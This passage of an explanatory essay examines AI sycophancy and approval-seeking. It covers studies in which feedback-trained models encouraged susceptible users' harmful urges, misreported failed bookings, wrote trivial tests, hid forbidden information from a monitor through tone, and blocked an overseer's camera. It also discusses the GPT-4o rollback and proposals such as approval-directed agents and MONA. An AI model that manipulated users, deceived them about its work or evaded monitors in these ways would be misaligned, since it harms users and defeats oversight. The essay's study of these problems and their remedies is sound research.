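The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs it received. They did this for four kinds of conversation.

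| Conversation | What earned a thumbs-up | What the AI learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
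| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model's earlier safety training discouraged it. An AI trained for approval has an incentive to influence whoever gives that approval. The booking assistant, for example, couldn't fix the tool, but it could change what the user believed about the booking. Approval-directed designs, which rate an action by what an overseer thinks of it now, don't have this incentive.

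Real users would not all reward such behaviour, so the researchers then made only a few of the therapist's users easy to win over. Those users' backgrounds suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while everyone else's suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the AI learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified the susceptible users from cues in the conversation, and the result held when the researchers removed the direct hints about gullibility.

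This makes the problem hard to notice. If the AI behaves badly in every conversation with those 2% and nowhere else, a developer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests) didn't help much either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared.

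Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the models' scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training was more effective, although it sometimes replaced one kind of deception with another. For example, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

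The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They called this "motivated reasoning", but cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The researchers built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so the study can't show how common such weaknesses are. It does show that a model can find them through ordinary trial and error, even if nobody intends it to. Paid annotators are less exposed to this because the AI normally has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on most annotators.

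### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for how its models should behave, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Other changes affected how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward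 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well on the standard tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

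By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

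The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings will make the model flatter them more, and it will then do better on a test that counts their ratings. The experts may have found the change easier to notice because they weren't asking for advice about their own lives.

OpenAI wrote this account within days of the rollback and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data alone. Some users didn't regret using GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI later withdrew it.

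### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often AI models take the user's side and how this affects the user. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful behaviour.

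The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set either to take their side or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were in the group that got the flattering AI.

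| Question | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Would you apologise or otherwise repair things? | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| How good were the AI's answers? | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects hardly changed when the researchers took account of personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. One possible cause is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

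Training needs only a steady difference in score to favour one kind of answer, so a 9% difference in rated quality can be enough, even if it may look small beside the changes in people's view of the conflict. The developer can't tell from the ratings that someone didn't apologise.

Every group in the study received advice, so part of the difference could come from the other AI making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and didn't follow up to see whether they apologised. In the second experiment, nobody judged who had been right in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The results are strong evidence that flattery changes people's judgement and that people rate it highly. The researchers didn't ask whether participants would rather be reassured or keep the friendship, so the study doesn't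 show whether flattery works against what they want.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

One remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they can see how it turned out. Waiting months is rarely practical, so in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome and show it to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

This could help in the founder's case. Suppose she rates a review by how likely her company seems to survive once she has read it. Her estimate is 90% after the praise and 40% after the warning, so immediate feedback favours the praise. A simulator estimates the chance of survival from her accounts, without using either review. If she believes the praise, she launches at once, and the simulated chance is 20%. If she heeds the warning, she waits to raise more money, and the chance is 50%. Feedback after the simulation therefore favours the warning. The AI gains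 nothing by making her too hopeful, because her hopes now affect the score only through what they lead her to do.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about it. The researchers scored each outcome by its true usefulness. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

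When a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback from a language model playing the customer, satisfaction rose throughout training while usefulness fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and usefulness both rose.

The researchers then recruited 200 people through Prolific, and each shopped with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Those who had bought the product could then return it.

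| Result with real people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots score almost the same in the first row, so a company that compared them by customer satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. On a public test that didn't involve shopping, the second chatbot was slightly less sycophantic than the original model, and the first was slightly more so.

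A customer finds out straight away whether a television has 8K resolution, but a business plan takes months to succeed or fail, for many reasons. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. Errors in the simulator don't give the AI a reason to deceive, because its answer can't change them, but they still produce wrong scores. If the simulation included the founder's assumption that revenue would arrive before the cash ran out, the praise would get the higher score.

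The method also assumes that people judge outcomes by what they want. Someone could lose a friend because they didn't apologise, never learn that this was the reason, and rate the flattering advice just as highly a year later. A simulation would help only if it included the friend.

### Stated aims and how to test them

Developers can also state that they want something other than approval. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and already did when the April update went out. OpenAI said that stating a goal isn't enough without strong tests. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch even when users in an A/B test liked the model.

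That changes which judgements count. An expert reading a conversation about someone else's quarrel has less reason to enjoy the flattery in it, as do the forum members whose verdicts Cheng and colleagues used. A developer could run a test like theirs before every release without asking users for ratings. The test would replace the user's approval with that of bystanders, who aren't being flattered but know less about what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues note that their human answers probably reflect American norms, so a model could pass the test by siding with American commenters against a user from another country.

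A general test can also miss behaviour that an AI shows only to some people. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did well on public sycophancy tests but encouraged a few susceptible users to harm themselves. The researchers therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those the model was trained on, which only the developer can do. Even in those conversations, the language models they used as judges recognised open encouragement of drug use or theft but often missed the booking assistant's remarks about the weather.

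## Judging plans by present approval instead of seeking future approval

The simulated booking assistant couldn't fix its broken tool, so it learned to change what users believed, because it was rewarded only for the thumbs-up they gave afterwards. An AI has no such reason to change people's beliefs if it chooses actions by what people think of those actions beforehand. Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper that made RLHF prominent, proposed this design in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent.

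### Two plans and two ratings

Christiano describes an overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh might review only a small share of the proposed actions, while Arthur predicts his ratings for the rest.

An approval-maximising AI also cares about Hugh's ratings, but it chooses the action that will lead to the highest ratings later, by whatever route:

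$$\text{approval-directed: } \max_a E[R_{\text{now}}(a)], \qquad \text{approval-maximising: } \max_a E[R_{\text{later}} \mid a]$$

Here *R*<sub>now</sub>(*a*) is the rating the overseer would give action *a* if they considered it today. *R*<sub>later</sub> is the rating they will give after the action has had its effects, including its effects on the overseer.

Suppose the founder's AI adviser has two possible plans for the coming year. It could go through the accounts with her every month, or it could gradually convince her that anyone who criticises her company is jealous, until she trusts only the adviser.

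| Plan | Her rating if she considers the plan now | Her rating once it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the accounts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turn her against her critics | 0.1 | 0.95 |

An approval-maximising adviser turns her against her critics because she would later rate that 0.95, compared with 0.7 for going through the accounts. An approval-directed adviser uses her present ratings, which are 0.1 for the manipulation and 0.7 for the accounts, so it goes through the accounts. It may know that the manipulation would succeed, but it doesn't use her future rating to choose.

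Christiano also thinks actions are much easier to judge than whole futures, which might take people generations of learning to evaluate. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence, not where it actually is. The design also makes an AI easier to correct. If Hugh would approve of Arthur shutting down when told to, Arthur shuts down, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but it won't work against him.

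Hugh's ratings need to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because it wastes only a few minutes, its expected rating is about 0.999. That is higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur takes the detour.

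### Demski's comparison with utility functions

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with observation-utility agents, an earlier solution to the simpler problem of wireheading. *Wireheading* is when an AI gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. Suppose an AI's utility function counts the bridges it builds. If the AI picks the plan that will make the function report the highest number, its best option is to rewrite the function to report a million. An observation-utility agent avoids this by scoring every plan with its current function, which gives the rewriting plan a zero because it builds no bridges.

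Scoring plans with the unaltered function fails if that function measures how much people like the result. An agent could brainwash people into liking the result, and even the unaltered function would give that plan a high score. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. An approval-directed agent applies the same solution to people by having them judge the plan before it can change them.

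| How the AI scores a plan | Rewriting the utility function | Brainwashing the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| By what the function will report afterwards | High score | High score |
| By the current function, which measures how much people like the result | Low score | High score |
| By what the current overseer thinks of the plan | Low score | Low score |

One of the two main difficulties Demski sees is whether anyone can trust the AI's learned model of the overseer. The AI needs such a model because an overseer can't check every plan it considers. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, points out that even a person going about their day considers several plans a second.

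A learned model can go wrong even if every label is correct. In Demski's discussion of bridges, an AI that has seen examples labelled "building a bridge" might conclude that the phrase means "whatever people gave this label during training". That reading fits the data at least as well as the intended one, and more examples of the same kind can't rule it out. Demski suggests asking people to classify cases from imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. But people would first have to understand how the AI describes those worlds, which is itself a hard problem.

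The other difficulty is competing with AI systems that plan ahead. Byrnes gives the example of an AI trying to invent new nanotechnology. The AI may think of an experiment that the overseer has never heard of, so the overseer's opinion doesn't show whether the experiment is worth trying.

The same thing could happen to the founder. Suppose her adviser has a third plan, an unfamiliar way of financing the company. She would rate it 0.4 now and 0.9 in a year, once she had seen it work. The approval-directed adviser would still choose to go through the accounts, because it ignores any later rise in her approval, whether from manipulation or from good results.

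### Christiano's answers and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano accepts that the overseer's judgement limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, and wants to use AI to improve that judgement. Hugh, the overseer, could ask other approval-directed systems to help him evaluate Arthur's proposals. Together they could spend days on a decision that Arthur makes in seconds. Developers would start with a simple AI overseen by an ordinary person, then make the AI more capable only as its overseers improved. They could use existing training methods, with ratings that people gave after thinking a question through with AI help. Christiano expects that people could spend perhaps a week on such a question, but leaves open whether this would inform them well enough.

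He also considered what could go wrong when an AI looks for the action people would approve of *most*. That action might be one they misunderstand, or one that comes with an irresistible but misleading argument. In an extreme case, just opening the proposal could let the AI take over the overseer's computer.

Christiano did not think these dangers ruled out the design. The AI has a reason to manipulate people only through the proposals it shows them, not through its actions in the world, so it gains nothing from a year-long campaign to change the overseer's mind. He hoped to apply the same rule to the AI's internal decisions. An AI that took only the mental steps Hugh would approve of wouldn't search for mistakes in his ratings, because he wouldn't approve of the search. Christiano thought the biggest open question was whether developers could organise an AI's thinking this way.

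One reader imagined showing every possible action to a simulated copy of Hugh, and expected the search to find one that brainwashed the copy. A reply conceded that a long enough search will always find actions Hugh misjudges, and recommended that Hugh be smarter than whatever generates the proposals. Best-of-*n* selection will also find misjudged actions if *n* is large enough.

Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano reports it, is that a model of human approval might generalise incorrectly. The model might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but use a utility function or a way of estimating probabilities that differs from theirs. It could then predict that people would approve of an action that kills them.

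Christiano was not impressed, because a human would find this prediction comically bad. Even a rough understanding of people is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. He thinks any roughly correct model will lead an AI to ask people what to do and to avoid manipulating them, which leaves time to correct its smaller mistakes. He acknowledged that the prediction may seem absurd only because we are humans predicting other humans.

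Ryan Carey, another participant in the discussion, thought that Christiano was right about actions like those people normally take, but that an AI searching for the highest rating would go beyond them. The measurements of over-optimisation support Carey, since predictors become less reliable as an AI's answers move away from the ones raters saw. But the errors those predictors made, such as overrating long answers, are much smaller than predicting that people would approve of their own deaths.

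### Pride as imagined approval

In 2025 and 2026, Byrnes argued that human pride already works like an approval-directed agent. He has always doubted that Christiano's training methods could produce very powerful AI, but thinks the underlying idea is worth saving.

His example is Alex, who admires Hugh. Hugh values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick, he feels ashamed of the idea. The imagined Hugh judges the plan before Alex acts, as the current overseer does in Demski's comparison. Alex might still go through with it if he had strong enough reasons, so pride only makes deception less likely.

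Byrnes attributes this to an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when someone they admire thinks well of them, and they also feel good when they only imagine that person's approval. This can happen even if the admired person is dead or fictional, when deception couldn't win their approval. The brain mechanism Byrnes proposes is a hypothesis. His evidence that people act this way is mostly everyday observation, such as people staying honest when they are sure nobody will find out.

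A reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. An imagined mentor can only repeat what Alex already believes, so it can't tell him that he has misunderstood, as a living mentor could. Byrnes replied that he wanted to understand a kind of motivation that brains can evidently have, and wasn't offering a plan for safe AI. He also thinks pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval.

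He returned to the question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), partly as a debate with himself. On the pessimistic side, he argues that pride needs regular contact with people who might catch and shame us, since we can start to think and behave badly when we are isolated or have unchecked power. A superintelligent AI would have little reason to fear getting caught. On the optimistic side, he answers that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that designers might be able to build an AI that needs less of this contact. He concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

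He is wary of teaching an AI to care about a particular person's approval. The examples that earn Hugh's approval all share that approval, but some of them may not be honest. Seeming honest is probably also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across. The AI could therefore end up lying to gain approval. As with Demski's bridge labels, the same examples fit both the intended lesson and a worse one.

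Byrnes would rather start with something the AI enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves wine tends to admire people who know about it, and may come to take pride in being an expert. Byrnes thinks an AI that disliked being confused might similarly come to take pride in finding the truth and explaining it clearly. He admits that this route is convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand how it works in people.

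### Training for one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a version of approval-direction on working systems. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an AI to choose each action for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the future.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. With the discount γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the two methods maximise

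$$\text{ordinary: } r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_1^{I} + r_1^{A}$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for the action and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much it improves the prospects for later steps.

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets more reward if the program passes those tests. The table uses invented rewards and does not discount later ones.

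| Tests | Overseer's reward for the tests | Later reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA favours the thorough ones because it compares only 0.9 with 0.7 when it trains the AI to write tests. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the trivial tests are part of a trick, as long as they look slightly worse.

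Farquhar and colleagues built this task and two others. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, for the tasks with text and code, and much simpler software for the one with boxes. They compared ordinary training with MONA using the same rewards.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Trivial tests and poor programs | Better programs, according to separate tests |
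| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the new text | Text that secretly conveyed the nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | The AI blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The AI pushed in one box |

On the programming task, the AI trained with MONA earned less measured reward during training but wrote better programs, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have picked the wrong AI.

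The researchers had constructed the loan data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text, but the AI learned to convey it through tone. Its summary favourably described the finances of a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the AI warned that she had very little money to spare.

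The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the AI for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think this happened because the AI already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In the box-pushing task, the researchers varied how far ahead the AI looked and how accurate the overseer's estimates were. Looking further ahead made the AI more likely to block the camera. When the estimates were less accurate, the AI had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a range of distances at which it pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

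Overseers have to judge a plan by how it looks rather than by its results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried rewarding each loan summary according to the result when a frozen copy of the model used it to make the decision. The AI went back to hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to that tone. This suggests a risk in giving feedback after seeing the consequences, which Liang and colleagues did to make shopping advice more honest. Their method helps when people can't foresee a result, but it may also reward an AI for influencing the result in ways nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight, combined with other methods for catching individual bad answers, will be safer for AI systems that are much more capable than people.

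### What MONA depends on, and what it costs

Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, and asked why MONA doesn't lead the AI to write trivial tests. A trivial test can be correct, and the language model that scored the tests was told to check only whether they were valid and correct. Lindner thought it had probably also given higher scores to thorough tests, as a human might, but the researchers hadn't run an experiment that rewarded correctness alone. If the scoring model rated trivial tests just as highly, nothing in MONA would discourage them, and the result would depend on which kind the AI happened to try first.

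Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made in 2020. People judge a step by imagining where it leads, and they may be wrong. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book an AI is writing and imagine a bestseller, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval would then reward the first step of a bad plan. Lindner had already said that a very capable AI might be able to make such a plan look good. But he expected the harmful plans an AI was likely to find first to look strange to people, and he expected that MONA would give it no incentive to look for more convincing ones.

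MONA also does nothing to prevent tricks that take only one step. In some of the experiments, the AI wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such tricks are easier to notice than plans spread over many steps, and advise developers to make each step no larger than people can judge accurately.

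Training an AI this way limits its performance because it won't learn good plans that people fail to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues doubted that MONA could have found it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the day, and recommended better monitoring first. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

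### Present approval can still be mistaken

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent flattery, because flattery takes only one step. An approval-directed adviser wouldn't plot to make the founder dependent on praise, but it would praise her plan if she would approve of the praise today. What she approves of depends on how carefully she considers it, as these invented ratings illustrate.

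| How she considers the two reviews | Praise | Warning about the cash |
|---|---|---|
| She reads them at the end of a long day | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| She spends an hour on them with her accounts and an accountant | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both rows describe present approval, and neither involves manipulation. Christiano's definition uses the second, because Hugh is supposed to consider each action at length. But Christiano worried that very long reflection could change what people care about, so he preferred something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

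An approval-directed AI could also try to infer the founder's goals from her behaviour. Christiano expects it to do this whenever it helps predict her ratings, and to set the inferred goals aside if she would object to the result. This protects her if the AI infers her goals wrongly, but not from her own mistakes, because the AI still defers to her judgement.

Careful judgements are expensive to collect. If each comparison required an hour with an accountant, like the founder's, 300,000 comparisons would occupy 150 raters and 150 accountants for a full working year.

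## Whether people would resist an AI that optimises for approval

An AI adviser that goes by the founder's hurried thumbs-up will keep praising her plan, and she will have no complaint until the money runs out. Taylor still expects that agentic people would have motives to keep an AI that optimises for human approval from controlling the future. Taylor made the claim in one sentence of a comment, without spelling out the reasoning. It can be reconstructed in four steps:

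1. People have aims that differ from what they approve of.
2. A powerful AI that optimises for approval will bring about outcomes that people approve of but that defeat their aims.
3. People can foresee this.
4. People who act on aims have reason to protect them.

If all four statements are true, people have a motive to keep such an AI out of power.

People who have a motive to resist the AI may still not resist it. Suppose someone would gain 1,000 units from stopping the AI and lose 1 unit by joining a campaign against it. If one more campaigner raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000, joining brings an expected gain of 0.1 units, which is less than the loss. Everyone might reason this way and not join, even though they all want the AI stopped. People may also keep quiet because they think everyone else approves of the AI, as in Kuran's account of unpopular governments.

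Letting an AI control the future is also different from using one for everyday tasks. Someone can sensibly ask a flattering chatbot to draft an email, because they can throw the draft away, and still refuse to let it run the country. The popularity of chatbots and the complaints about them are therefore both weak evidence about whether Taylor's claim is true.

### How far approvals and aims differ

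If people's values are their motives, the evidence supports the first step of Taylor's argument. People approve of self-driving cars they wouldn't buy, and they engage with political tweets they would rather not see. The gap between judgements and motives is small in many everyday matters, but the argument requires only a large gap in some important matter.

People have little reason to resist some gaps between what they approve of and what they want. The founder approves of the praise because she is mistaken about her cash, so checking her bank forecast could bring her approval back in line with her aim. She has more reason to worry about an AI that benefits from her mistake and can keep her from discovering it.

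Whether an AI would prolong its overseer's mistakes to win approval depends on how it uses that approval. An approval-directed AI may repeat the overseer's mistakes but gains nothing by prolonging them, while an approval-maximising AI gains from anything that raises the overseer's later ratings. In one experiment, ordinary RLHF taught language models to defend wrong answers more convincingly, which is a small case of approval-maximising. People judged those tasks within minutes, so the experiment shows the direction in which training pushes a model but doesn't establish how far a much more capable AI would go.

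### An AI that changes what people approve of

People have a further reason to resist if the AI can change their approval as well as exploit it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility mathematically. In the model, a person's reward function depends on their "cognitive state", which includes their beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things, and the AI's actions can change that state. Most methods instead assume that a person has one fixed reward function.

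In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the AI −100 the first time. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it +100 each time. The table shows the sum of his ratings, with doing nothing counted as 0.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI always shows him conspiracy theories | Total if it does nothing |
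|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

An AI that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because his original objection lowers the total only once, while his later approval adds to it at every later step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. Suppose the founder rates an honest adviser 0.7 every month. Turning her against her critics would take three months, during which she would rate the adviser 0.2, and 0.95 every month afterwards. Her ratings over nine months would total 6.3 either way, so an adviser that plans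 more than nine months ahead gets a higher total by manipulating her.

Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some, but not all, of these incentives. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

The deeper problem is deciding which version of Bob the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. The table shows what each answer implies if Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories.

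| Preferences the AI serves | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Rewards changing people |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Can hold him to views he would have outgrown |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on them |
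| Those he has at each moment, with a ban on changing them | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence too |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Permits clickbait and limits planning |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those he could come to have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

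Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to serving people's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Serving the preferences someone starts with protects Bob here, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

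Bob's ratings alone can't determine which preferences should count, because the same ratings could describe a very different case. If the influence led a child to love piano lessons they had disliked at first, instead of leading Bob to conspiracy theories, many people would approve of it. In Bob's case they object to the kind of change, or to how it came about, and his ratings show neither.

Bob's case also complicates Taylor's forecast. Bob has a motive to resist before the AI changes his aims, but afterwards he wants it to continue. People therefore have to act before the change to protect their current aims.

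### Foreseeing the danger

When asked in general terms, a fair number of people say they don't want an AI to influence them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers, averaging 40 words, from all 1,500 PRISM participants, who were asked to imagine instructing an AI and describe how it should behave. Of these, 265 (18%) opposed an AI that influences its users or is biased, 12 favoured one, and 5 had mixed or unclear views. Some wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human".

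The request didn't mention influence, so these people raised it themselves, and 94% of them were against it. The other 1,218 may have objected too, or may not have cared. The 18% also includes people who only wanted an AI without political or cultural bias, which is different from wanting to protect their own aims. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers reached only moderate agreement across all the categories (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

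People are worse at recognising a particular case. Participants in sycophancy studies trusted the flattering AI more, and shoppers rated an honest chatbot and a misleading one similarly until they found out what they had bought. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, people did little better than chance at picking the AI that would make better choices for them. The founder could sincerely say in a survey that an AI shouldn't manipulate people, and then give a thumbs-up to the reviewer that flatters her.

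How much this weakens Taylor's argument depends on how an AI would come to control the future. If a government proposed to put one in charge, the public would debate it, and people who had never noticed the problem could learn of it from others. If control passed to the AI through millions of small decisions to follow its advice, there might never be an obvious moment to object. Each decision would look like everyday use, where people often fail to notice what is happening.

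### What people give up to stay in control

Economists have tested whether people value making their own decisions even when it doesn't improve the result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the value of the right to decide from the value of the money it brings. They found the point at which a participant was just willing to hand a decision to someone else. They then presented the possible payoffs from keeping and from delegating the decision as lotteries with no decision attached, and measured how much the participant valued each.

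Suppose someone is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it, even though the payoffs are worth $10 to them if they keep it and $12 if they delegate it. The right to decide must then be worth $2 to them. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their subjects valued this right for its own sake.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found a similar tendency in a simple choice task. Participants paid to control their own payoffs more often than they should have if they only wanted the most money, whether they stood to gain or lose. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the analysis accounted for participants' own estimates of how well they would do.

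These experiments show that people could put up some resistance even to an AI that made better decisions than they do. Taylor's argument doesn't cover this case, because in it people resist an AI that would fail their aims. The experiments involve modest sums and single decisions, so they don't show how much people would give up to keep control of a society.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is closer to the future Taylor has in mind. The machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. You would approve of everything that happened, but you would never write the novel or make the friend.

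When Dan Weijers asked students whether they would enter a version of Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of pleasant experiences, about 84% declined (*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 2014). But in an earlier study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave (*If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, 2010). Nearly half chose to stay when told only that their real life was quite different, and almost nine in ten did when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison.

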